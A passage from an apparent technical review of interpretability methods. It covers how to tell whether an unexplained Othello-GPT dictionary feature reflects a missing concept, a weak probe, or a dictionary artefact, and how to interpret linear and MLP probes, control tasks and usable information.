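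*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removed this limitation for short formulas. Its algorithm calculates the highest and lowest scores that each partial formula could lead to. It discards a partial formula when its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another, so it never discards the best formula. On a vocabulary of 1,198 overlapping concepts, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search.

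| Network | Units where beam search and exact search differ | Mean IoU for these units, beam search | Mean IoU for these units, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search often missed the best formula, but that formula scored only slightly higher than the one it returned. A better search would therefore not fix the low scores for short formulas on this vocabulary. The cause could still be the length limit, the vocabulary or the units themselves. The flattening curve in the 2020 experiment makes the length limit less likely for units like the ones tested there.

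Sometimes the two searches found different formulas with the same score. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". They differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset has no such image, so the scores can't show which formula is right.

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) varied the formula length from one to five concepts using a method called INVERT. The method needs labels only for whole images and scores a formula by AUC, the probability that a random image satisfying the formula activates the neuron more strongly than a random image that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested 50 neurons from each of four image classifiers, using 1,000 image classes and 473 broader categories.

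With no other restriction, a single class usually had the highest AUC, so longer formulas hardly helped. When formulas had to cover a minimum share of the images (up to 1%), longer ones scored better, but the broader explanations were less precise. The metric partly explains this pattern. Suppose a neuron is equally active on 20 of 1,000 equally common classes and inactive on the rest. Any one of the 20 classes has an AUC of about 0.99, yet it accounts for only 5% of the images that activate the neuron. So if AUC stops rising after length one, that doesn't show that one concept is enough to explain the neuron.

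### Training a strong learner on the raw input

The part of a network that computes a feature predicts it perfectly from the raw input, so a perfect predictor always exists. We can train a separate learner on the raw input to check whether it can find a good predictor with the available data.

For N6674, we could train a small transformer from scratch to predict from the move list whether the entry is active, and train a second network of similar size to predict the same thing from the 700 facts. If the second succeeds, the facts are sufficient, whether or not the first does. If only the first succeeds, the facts may well lack something, since the feature can be learned from this many examples. If both fail, we learn little from the second network's failure, because a network of this kind would have failed even with all the information.

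The comparison can mislead because the same feature may be easy to compute from one input and hard to compute from the other. If nobody has passed, a transformer can tell whether it is White's turn from the latest move's position in the sequence, but a probe given only which squares are full has to compute whether their number is odd or even. A learner could therefore succeed with the moves and fail with the squares, even though the squares determine the answer. The reverse can also happen, since what stands on a given square is a single fact on Zhang's list, but computing it from the moves requires working out every flip.

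### Deleting a known concept

Before we trust a diagnostic on an unexplained feature, we can test it on features we understand. We choose a feature that the vocabulary explains well, delete the responsible concept from the vocabulary, and check whether the diagnostic detects that a concept is missing. If we do this for many features, we can estimate how often the diagnostic is right.

Deleting a fact from a long list may not remove the information, because other facts can imply it. For N3534, removing "an opponent's piece is on square 8" changes little, because the list also gives the colour of each piece and whose turn it is. Even if we delete every fact about square 8, we can work out its contents from the other 35 squares and the total number of discs of each colour. Both kinds of deletion are useful as long as we keep them separate. If the remaining facts still determine the feature,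 the probe is too weak or the formula too long; if they don't, information is missing, which we can confirm with same-description pairs.

Suppose a diagnostic reports an insufficient vocabulary for 80 of 100 features whose information we removed, and for 40 of 100 whose information is still there in a less convenient form. Such a report would then double the odds that information is missing. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of missing information would rise to 67%, which is too low to settle the question.

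The features we understand are mostly simple, so these error rates may not apply to harder features. We can partly avoid this problem by using artificial targets. A program can calculate whether a move is legal on each of the 32 squares outside the centre, and the board facts determine all 32 answers. If we fit Zhang's trees and forests to these targets without adding any legal-move concepts to the list, any "Feature Insufficient" verdict would be wrong as a claim that information is missing. If many of the targets score between 0.8 and 0.9, N6674's scores are typical of a feature that the board facts fully determine.

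### Adding a candidate concept

We can also add the concept we think is missing and see whether the score improves. Bykov and colleagues did this for an image-classifier neuron that INVERT had labelled "African chameleon". Earlier research had found that such classifiers sometimes rely on Chinese watermarks, so the team added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, made by overlaying random watermarks on existing images. The label changed to "Chinese text", and the AUC rose to 0.99.

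La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, made it easier to add concepts by using a segmentation model, which marks where things are in an image, to find any concept a user names. One neuron's explanation was "trade name", a label that also covers brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. But the neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which the original dataset had no labels for. When the researchers added these labels, the new explanation included them and had a higher IoU.

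They argue that bad suggestions do no harm, because the search discards any concept that matches the neuron less well than the existing ones. But a concept can also match by chance. If adding a concept leaves the other concepts' labels unchanged, the best score on the search data can't fall. Both studies report scores from the data they used to choose the explanation, so we can't tell how much of each improvement would carry over to new images.

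A stricter version fits the probe on one set of data, chooses among candidates on a second, and scores the final choice on a third. For Othello, we should assign whole games to each set, because successive positions in a game are very similar. The final set also needs to be large enough to detect small gains. With 1,000 active positions, a recall of 0.86 has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a gain of one point could easily be chance. In a separate run, we should add an equal number of irrelevant concepts to see how much the score changes just from having more facts to choose from.

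A gain on fresh data shows that the concept helps this probe, but the old vocabulary may already have contained the information, as in the parity example. The concept may also be too broad or too narrow. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) suggests checking whether every subcategory of a neuron's broad label also activates the neuron. If "shop" is the right label, for instance, bakeries and bookshops should both activate it.

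### Shuffling the target

A probe with enough facts to choose from can find a rule that fits pure noise. To measure what scores arise by chance, we shuffle the feature's values among the inputs, keep the descriptions fixed, and repeat the whole procedure perhaps a hundred times, including any choice of depth or concepts. Control tasks with random labels serve a similar purpose for reading probes.

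The chance level is often higher than people expect. On balanced data, a probe that always answers "active" has an F1 of 0.667, so the tree's 0.818 on N6674 is less impressive than it looks. Chance is a bigger problem with very small samples, such as Zhang's minimum of three active and three inactive examples. If a fact is true half the time and unrelated to the feature, it separates six such examples perfectly with probability 1/32. Among 700 independent facts like this, about 22 would do so. Real facts are correlated and often rare, so the actual number would be different, but a perfect fit to six examples is no evidence of an explanation. Testing on enough fresh examples would expose most of these chance fits.

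To account for chance, Bykov and colleagues test whether each explanation's AUC differs significantly from 0.5. The test assumes the concept was chosen in advance, but the method picked it as the best of many. At the usual 5% level, about 74 of 1,473 unrelated concepts would pass. Shuffling corrects for this because it repeats the search for each shuffle.

If a feature is active only late in the game, any fact about a crowded board predicts it fairly well. If we shuffle the target only among positions with the same move number, it stays active late in the game, so the probe's score on the shuffled target shows how much of the original score came from timing alone. Shuffling can cast doubt on a probe's success, but it doesn't explain a failure.

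### A proposed protocol for N6674

These tests could settle most of the uncertainty about N6674, starting with more data. A typical live entry in its layer is active in about one position in thirty. Zhang's games contain about 184 million moves, so if N6674 is typical, it is active in roughly six million positions, compared with the 1,000 that Zhang used. We could fit probes to 200,000 positions and test them on separate games, with active positions as common as in ordinary play. A shuffled run would give the chance level.

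Next, we would compare games that reach the same board with the same player to move. If N6674 almost always takes similar values in both games, the facts contain nearly all the information needed to predict it, and "Feature Insufficient" is wrong as a claim that information is missing. If the values often differ by a large amount, we would add the latest move to the comparison, and then the earlier ones. Differences that remain when all 700 facts match would prove that the vocabulary lacks something, and we could look for it in those pairs of games.

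If the board does determine N6674, we would train a neural network on the 144 board facts. If the network predicted N6674 well, that would confirm that the forest was too weak. We could then look for the concept that makes the rule short, starting with the 32 facts about which moves are legal. The discs that each legal move would flip are also good candidates, since Zhang suspects that the layer's hard features mostly concern flips. If a shallow tree given these facts predicts N6674 on fresh games, and adding irrelevant facts doesn't help as much, then explaining N6674 required a concept that every Othello player already has.

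If neither the neural network nor the new concepts help, we would train the same kind of network on the move list and fit the trees and forests to the 32 legal-move targets. This would show whether our learners can handle features this difficult. If they can't, we shouldn't draw a conclusion about N6674 yet.

Zhang ran only the depth sweep and the comparison between trees and forests. No one appears to have published results on Othello features using same-description pairs, learners trained on the raw input, or deleted concepts. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have lengthened formulas, replaced beam search with exact search, and added missing concepts, but in separate studies and on different neurons.

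## When the feature itself is badly chosen

The tests so far can reveal a fault in the vocabulary or the probe, but the feature itself may be a poor thing to explain. Suppose a neuron is active when either square 8 holds an opponent's piece or a certain corner is full, because the network stores these two unrelated facts along overlapping directions. The vocabulary contains both facts, and a small tree predicts the neuron perfectly, but its rule, "A or B", combines facts that the network represents separately. If the neuron mixed twenty facts, a tree of depth ten would fail, and a stronger probe would only return a longer list. A dictionary entry can also be an artefact of the dictionary's training.

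### Rules for raw neurons

Singh and colleagues described raw MLP neurons using decision trees with at most four questions, fitted to 6,000 games. One set of trees predicted a neuron's activation, and another predicted whether it was "on", meaning above 10% of its maximum. They joined the conditions along each path to a high-activation leaf with "and", then joined the resulting lists with "or" to describe the neuron.

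The trees reached an R-squared above 0.7 for just under half of the neurons in layer 5. The lasso did worse on R-squared, and a rule learner called RIPPER did worse on F1. The trees also relied more on the squares that each neuron's input weights suggest it reads.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the other neurons take part in more distributed computations or do not follow rules. But the trees were also very shallow. Suppose a move to A1 is legal because the opponent holds B1, C1 and D1 and the player holds E1. Confirming this takes five facts, including that A1 is empty, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss conjunctions of this length. More data would probably not have helped much, because with trees of depth eight, the number of neurons with an F1 above 0.7 hardly rose between 6,000 and 30,000 games. So for many of the unexplained neurons, we can't tell whether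 the neuron is a bad unit to explain or the tree was too shallow to explain it.

The rules that did fit describe something the network uses. Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with their trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, sharply reduced its accuracy.

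They also tested whether neurons are specific to the patterns in their rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then zeroed every neuron whose rule matched the target and compared positions that contained only the target with positions that contained only the control.

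| Effect on the move | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The effect reported in the abstract, about five to ten times stronger for the target, holds only for the two strictest thresholds on the outer squares. The average drop in probability is only about twice as large. So removing the neurons for one pattern also considerably lowers the move's probability when a different pattern makes the same move legal, perhaps because many of these neurons respond to both.

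A neuron that responds to several patterns is not necessarily a bad unit. If every pattern makes a move to G1 legal, we can summarise the long list of patterns as "a move to G1 is legal" and add that concept to the vocabulary. If the patterns concern unrelated squares, no such summary exists.

### A bag of heuristics

Singh and colleagues built on 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, who found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect patterns that make particular moves legal. Hundreds of raw neurons match the combined patterns for a single square with an F1 above 0.99. Lin and colleagues described the network as "a bag of heuristics", meaning it relies on many local rules instead of one general procedure.

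A heuristic can be easy to state and still match no sensible game concept. The neuron that responds to a move on A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". But an occupied square can hold a disc of either colour, so the neuron will sometimes be wrong. A researcher who tried to explain the neuron with "B4 has just flipped" would find only a rough match and might conclude that a concept was missing.

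Some evidence also suggests that single neurons are too small a unit. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not consist of rules of this kind. Rules for flipping discs also failed a direct test, which kept only the neurons matched to the rules that applied in a position and fixed the rest of the layer at their average activations. The layer then reproduced the network's flips no better than if every neuron had been fixed at its average, except in later layers, where many neurons remained. The test covered only one family of rules, so it is mild evidence against the bag of heuristics, but it suggests that a neuron can fit a rule well without being enough to carry it out.

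### Did superposition lower the scores?

Zhang attributes a ceiling of about 0.8 on Singh and colleagues' R-squared scores to superposition, but Singh and colleagues do not report such a ceiling or attribute their results to superposition. Besides the change of metric discussed earlier, the two studies used different networks, boards and vocabularies, and Zhang's trees allowed ten questions instead of four. Hundreds of raw neurons have an F1 above 0.99, so there is no general ceiling for neurons. Only 7% of Zhang's own transcoder entries score that high.

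Separating mixed features doesn't necessarily raise the average score. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two independent features with equal variance, and a probe can predict one perfectly and the other not at all. The neuron's R-squared is 0.5. After a perfect separation, one feature scores 1 and the other 0, so the average is still 0.5. The separation is useful because it shows which feature remains unexplained.

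A fair test would fit the same trees, using the same facts, to the 512 raw neurons in each layer of Zhang's network, but Zhang does not report this baseline.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

Zhang also argues that the dictionaries reconstruct the network so well that any unexplained features must be real properties of its representations. This matters for N6674 because a missing concept is a plausible explanation only if the entry corresponds to something in the network.

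Zhang uses "reconstruction" to mean that the network still ranks legal moves above illegal ones after a dictionary is inserted. Training did not penalize changes to the activations themselves, so a dictionary could change them considerably as long as the predictions remained good. The ranking can also stay the same when the network's scores change a lot. In one of Singh and colleagues' ablations, a legal move's score, before conversion to a probability, fell from 8.6 to 2.6. Illegal moves scored about 2.3, so the prediction still counted as accurate.

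One of Zhang's baselines shows the same problem. After the opening 13, 7, 8, White has only two legal moves, 9 and 19, so a perfect predictor of random play would give each a probability of 50%. In Zhang's experiment on layer 1, the two moves together received only 75.1% of the probability before any intervention, and the occupied square 7 received 19.6%. If both legal moves ranked above square 7, the accuracy measure would count this prediction as perfect. It is unclear whether the dictionary or the original network caused the error.

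High accuracy is also weak evidence about individual entries. In the pruning experiment described earlier, 800 transcoder entries in layer 5 were enough to keep accuracy at 99.5%, so the layer's other 2,351 live entries could be almost anything without affecting accuracy much.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in an idealised version of the problem, a dictionary can have zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the true features. In the paper's tests on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest values recovered 84.9% of the features, and transcoders recovered 23.6%. SAEs with learned thresholds, the type Zhang used, recovered none at the required similarity of 0.95. That result may partly reflect how those SAEs were tuned,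 and Zhang used a different training objective, but it is a reason not to assume that the dictionary entries are the network's own features.

The choice of dictionary also makes a large difference on a real Othello network. *From States to Dynamics* compared eight types of SAE on the same layer, each with 8,192 entries and between 184 and 260 of them active on average. It labelled entries with the facts about individual squares that those entries predicted with at least 95% precision, then rebuilt the board from the labels of the active entries. The F1 scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The comparison matched the SAEs only on sparsity, so some may have reconstructed the activations less accurately than others. Still, a researcher who used only the lowest-scoring SAE would have greatly underestimated how much of the board people can read from this layer.

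### Splitting and absorption

A penalty on active entries can make simple features look complicated. Suppose a network adds a vector d to its activations whenever an opponent's piece is on square 8, and also adds a perpendicular vector c if that piece has just flipped. The activation is then d for an opponent's piece that hasn't just flipped and d + c for one that has.

A dictionary with entries for d and c needs two active entries in the second case, whereas a dictionary with entries for d and d + c needs only one in either case. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second dictionary is sparser, so Zhang's penalty would be lower for it. An encoder can easily implement it, because if d and c have length 1, the dot product of the activation with d − c is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. In this dictionary, the entry for d is active when an opponent's piece is on square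 8 and has not just flipped.

In feature absorption, a specific entry takes over some of the cases of a general one. In Tang and colleagues' example, a "dog" entry is inactive for border collies because another entry detects them. They prove that hierarchies of concepts make such patterns possible and argue that training can get stuck in them.

If the specific entry takes one fifth of the cases, the rule "an opponent's piece is on square 8" has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. Its F1 on ordinary data is 0.889, just below Zhang's threshold of 0.9. A tree can add the exception with another question, but several exceptions would require a deeper tree. The longer rule would predict the general entry better, but it would mainly describe how the dictionary divided up the cases.

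In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general entry with several specific ones. Zhang switched off nine entries about square 8 in layer 4. Switching off just three of them had about three quarters of the effect of switching off all nine. This looks like splitting, though the entries may also track different facts about the square.

A more basic problem in the last layer is that the output alone does not determine which weights the encoder should give the active transcoder entries. Roughly 228 entries are active, but their weighted sum is a vector of only 128 numbers, so at least 100 independent changes to the weights would leave the sum unchanged. Zhang interprets the high number of active entries as a sign that the last layer's representation is dense, in which case a sparse dictionary may be unsuitable for it. This affects Zhang's overall results, because the last layer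 dominates them and the share of Feature Insufficient entries rises with depth.

### Training the dictionary again

We can check whether an entry depends on chance by training the dictionary again from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this with language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They counted an entry as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same matched entry in the other SAE. Only 42% of entries were shared for a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. *PhysSAE* (2026) also found low agreement in networks that solve physics equations, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35.

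A feature learned by one SAE can have a good explanation even when another SAE has no close match for it. One such feature in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most entries returned in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable entries were active less often, and removing them damaged the network's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But together the unstable entries covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. If the network uses many directions in a plane about equally, each run may pick different axes for that plane, and a researcher who tries to name one axis is looking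 for a concept that may not exist. It would be better to study the whole plane.

These results may not apply fully to Zhang's dictionaries. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also trained dictionaries on a network's predictions. It reports that its runs were robust to the random seed, but it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with smaller dictionaries found more than 90% of entries in both runs. Zhang reports no repeated runs.

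For N6674, we could train the layer's transcoder ten more times and look for an entry that is active at the same positions. If none of the runs produced one, searching for a missing concept would make little sense, and we should instead study the group of entries that covers the same region. If every run produced one, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the entry could still be an artefact, because the same sparsity penalty could cause the same absorption in every run.

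### Random networks as a baseline

An SAE entry can be easy to explain without reflecting anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled entry, then used it to judge whether marked words had activated the entry. In many settings, the explanations scored similarly for trained and random networks. When the researchers fed the trained network random noise in place of each word, the scores were close to chance.

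Unlike entries from trained networks, those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words and did not become more complex in later layers. The gap in scores was also wider for small models. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on chess found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

The result is most relevant to Zhang's early layers, where many entries record simple facts such as "square 27 has not been played". The input contains the moves, so a random transformer may preserve some of these facts. It is much less likely to compute who owns each disc, which requires tracking every flip. To compare the trained and random transformers, Zhang would have to train dictionaries to reconstruct activations, since a random transformer has no good move predictions to preserve.

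### What Zhang's interventions add

Zhang's six interventions, all on the same 32-move game, provide better evidence that some entries are real units. In one, Zhang swapped the activations of the layer 0 entries for "the move is 32" and "the move is 18" just after a move to square 32. The network's predictions changed as if the move had been to square 18. The combined probability of the two moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

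Another intervention zeroed an SAE entry in layer 2 that is active until someone plays square 16. This reduced the probability of a move to 16 by more than 90% at all 14 points in the game where that move was legal. Zeroing ten entries in layer 4 for an opponent's piece on square 20 raised the probability of moves that would be legal without that piece from 20.0% to 34.1%. Zeroing an unrelated entry raised it only to 20.4%.

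Zeroing the layer 0 entry for "square 19 has not been played" at a single step lowered the probability of playing square 19, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The probability fell from 40.5% to 21.4% according to the text, but to 8.5% according to the summary table. The table may refer to the version that zeroed the entry at every step.

Zhang chose entries whose rules were already known, because a rule predicts which moves should become more or less likely. The interventions therefore support the explanations of those entries, but none tested an unexplained entry such as N6674.

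In the pruning experiment, Zhang kept the 800 most active entries in layer 5, of which only 494 had a tree score above 0.9. The other 306 scored lower or had too few examples to analyse. In layer 4, the corresponding number was 64 out of 265. So the entries that keep the network accurate probably include some hard features, although pruning whole groups doesn't show that any particular one is necessary.

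We could test whether N6674 matters without knowing its rule by zeroing it in many games and comparing the effect with that of zeroing other entries that are active equally often. If N6674 had a much larger effect, it would be worth explaining, and the moves whose probabilities changed most would suggest which concepts to try.

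## Reading concepts out of activations, and why stronger probes are not always better

A reading probe takes in all the activations at one point in a network, so it does not depend on how a dictionary has divided them up. But it can mislead in a way that an explaining probe cannot, because it may predict a concept accurately by computing it from simpler information in the activations, even if the network has not computed the concept itself.

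### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained a linear and a nonlinear probe on each layer of their eight-layer Othello network. The linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x is the 512-number residual stream vector and softmax turns three scores (for empty, black and white) into probabilities. The nonlinear probe is a small MLP, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)). For comparison, they trained both probes on a network with random weights. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong.

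| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Linear | random | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| MLP | trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| MLP | random | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |

A probe that always predicts "empty" has an error rate of 47%, so about 47% of squares are full. A probe that correctly told full squares from empty ones but picked colours at random would have an error rate of about 23.5%. The linear probes on the trained network did only slightly better than that, so they had learned very little about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

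Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". Their linear probes correctly classified 99.0% of squares by layer 4 and 99.6% by layer 6. With the old labels, linear probes stayed at about 75% accuracy.

As in the earlier discussion of exclusive-or, a disc's absolute colour combines its relative colour with whose turn it is. Let s be 1 if a square is mine, −1 if it is yours and 0 if it is empty, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then the product st is 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. No weighted sum of s and t gives this product, but four ReLU units do:

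st = ½ [ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s)].

So if the network represents s and t linearly, an MLP probe needs only four hidden units to read a square's absolute colour. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post about the same discovery, Nanda speculates that Li's probe learned to do something like this. If so, the probe needed hidden units because it was trained to predict absolute colour instead of s and t. Nanda also trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move, where t is constant and absolute colour is therefore s or −s. The probe was almost perfectly accurate on those positions, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's positions once he reversed its answers. This is good evidence for the explanation, although it does not show what the MLP probe had learned.

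Some of the baseline figures in the paper by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg are puzzling. Their table lists 90.9% accuracy for the "mine" and "yours" probe at the very start of the residual stream. But they also report that a probe placed before the first attention heads distinguished empty squares from full ones only 76.8% of the time, so a probe there could not have reached 90.9% on the harder three-way question. The layer labels in the table are probably shifted. The table also lists an accuracy of 34% to 37% for a linear probe on a random network, which is worse than always predicting "empty". Li and colleagues' random-network results look more reliable, but they use the labels "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours".

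Zhang repeated the comparison on the 6×6 board with activations from 5,000 games. With relative labels, linear probes improved from 79.0% in layer 0 to 98.0% in layer 4, then fell to 96.8% in layer 5. The corresponding figure for absolute labels was 75.5%. Zhang says that an MLP probe adds at most 0.5 percentage points, but doesn't say whether this applies to both sets of labels. We would expect a gain this small for relative labels, but for absolute labels it would conflict with the large gain Li and colleagues found, unless Zhang's MLP failed to learn the product from this smaller dataset.

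Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on the concept we choose. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg give the example of a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law.

Both groups also tested whether the network uses what their probes read. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the MLP probe reported a board with one disc flipped. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted wrong predictions and missed moves. Without an intervention, the network averaged 2.72 errors.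 The gradient method reduced this to 0.12 and adding the direction reduced it to 0.10, so the network uses this record of the board.

The network may not rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as intended, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an intervention. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, including simpler ones that work when the board is nearly full.

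### Information that the input already contained

Information theory gives a general reason to be careful with strong probes. Write I(c; x) for the mutual information between a concept c and the input x, which measures in bits how much knowing x reduces our uncertainty about c. If h is the network's activation vector, computed from x, then the data-processing inequality states that

I(c; h) ≤ I(c; x).

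A layer can preserve or lose information about a concept, but it can't create any. The move list already determines the Othello board, so a network can at most keep that information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless representation. Nanda describes an extreme case in which a very powerful probe extracts the moves from the activations and computes the board itself.

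The random network is a useful check for this. It preserves some information about the moves, yet the MLP probe still got at least a quarter of the squares wrong, so the probe could not work out the whole board from that information. But on the trained network, the probe may still do a small final step, multiplying a record of "mine" and "yours" by whose turn it is. The check can't rule this out, because the random network provides no good record of "mine" and "yours" for the probe to multiply.

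### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe could learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its context, and trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the vector. They then designed a control task that randomly assigns one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Because each word keeps the same tag, the probe can also do well on new sentences.

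They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising random tags. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units left its accuracy almost unchanged and made it more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

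Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

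Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting probe looked like the least selective of the probes compared, because it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite, so selectivity seemed to give the wrong ranking. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. The representation also contributes, since the probe has to recognise a word to assign its random tag.

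High selectivity also doesn't prove that the network computed the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The Othello probes cast doubt on this. If we gave every board position its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new positions. The MLP probe for black and white would therefore appear highly selective even if the probe itself, rather than the network, were multiplying s by t.

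For Othello, we would need a control that measures what the probe can compute as well as what it can memorise. For example, we could train the same MLP probe to predict whether two distant squares hold discs of the same colour. The answer is also a product of two facts that a linear probe can read, and the network has no obvious use for it. If the probe learned this task as easily as it learned black and white, its success with black and white would be weak evidence that the network computes absolute colour.

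Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts available in their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written-out reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. One control assigns the same random label to all states at a given position, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

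The study measures selectivity as the difference in AUC between the real probe and its control. With the shuffled control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis and averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore detect something about success beyond a state's position. As with the Othello probes, they could be computing part of that information themselves rather than reading it from the activations.

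### Measuring information in bits

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for simple probes. If c is a yes-or-no concept that holds half the time, our uncertainty about it, H(c), is 1 bit. A probe that gives c the probability q(c | h) has an average loss of E[−log₂ q(c | h)] bits, and this can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once we know h. Therefore

I(c; h) ≥ H(c) − E[−log₂ q(c | h)].

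Suppose a linear probe has a loss of 0.6 bits and an MLP has a loss of 0.1. The linear probe shows that the activations contain at least 0.4 bits about the concept, and the MLP shows that they contain at least 0.9. If we want to know how much information is there, the MLP gives the better estimate regardless of how much computation it does, and we should always use the strongest probe we can train.

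That argument is correct, but mutual information is usually not what we want to know. The data-processing inequality implies that no layer contains more information about a concept than the raw input, so by this measure computing a concept never achieves anything. McGrath and colleagues suggest seeing layers as making information available to a probe with limited computing power. Xu and colleagues had made this idea precise in 2020 with a quantity that we can call usable information. For a chosen class of predictors 𝒱, let H_𝒱(c | h) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in 𝒱 can achieve from h, and let H_𝒱(c) be the lowest loss without seeing h. The usable information is

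I_𝒱(h → c) = H_𝒱(c) − H_𝒱(c | h).

Suppose an Othello square is always full, so that s is 1 or −1, and that s and t are independent and balanced. If the activations contain only s and t, they determine the disc's colour, st, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear probe, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, gives black and white equal probability, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer adds the product st to the activations, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same, so only the usable information reflects the computation. If 𝒱 includes every possible predictor, the two measures are equal.

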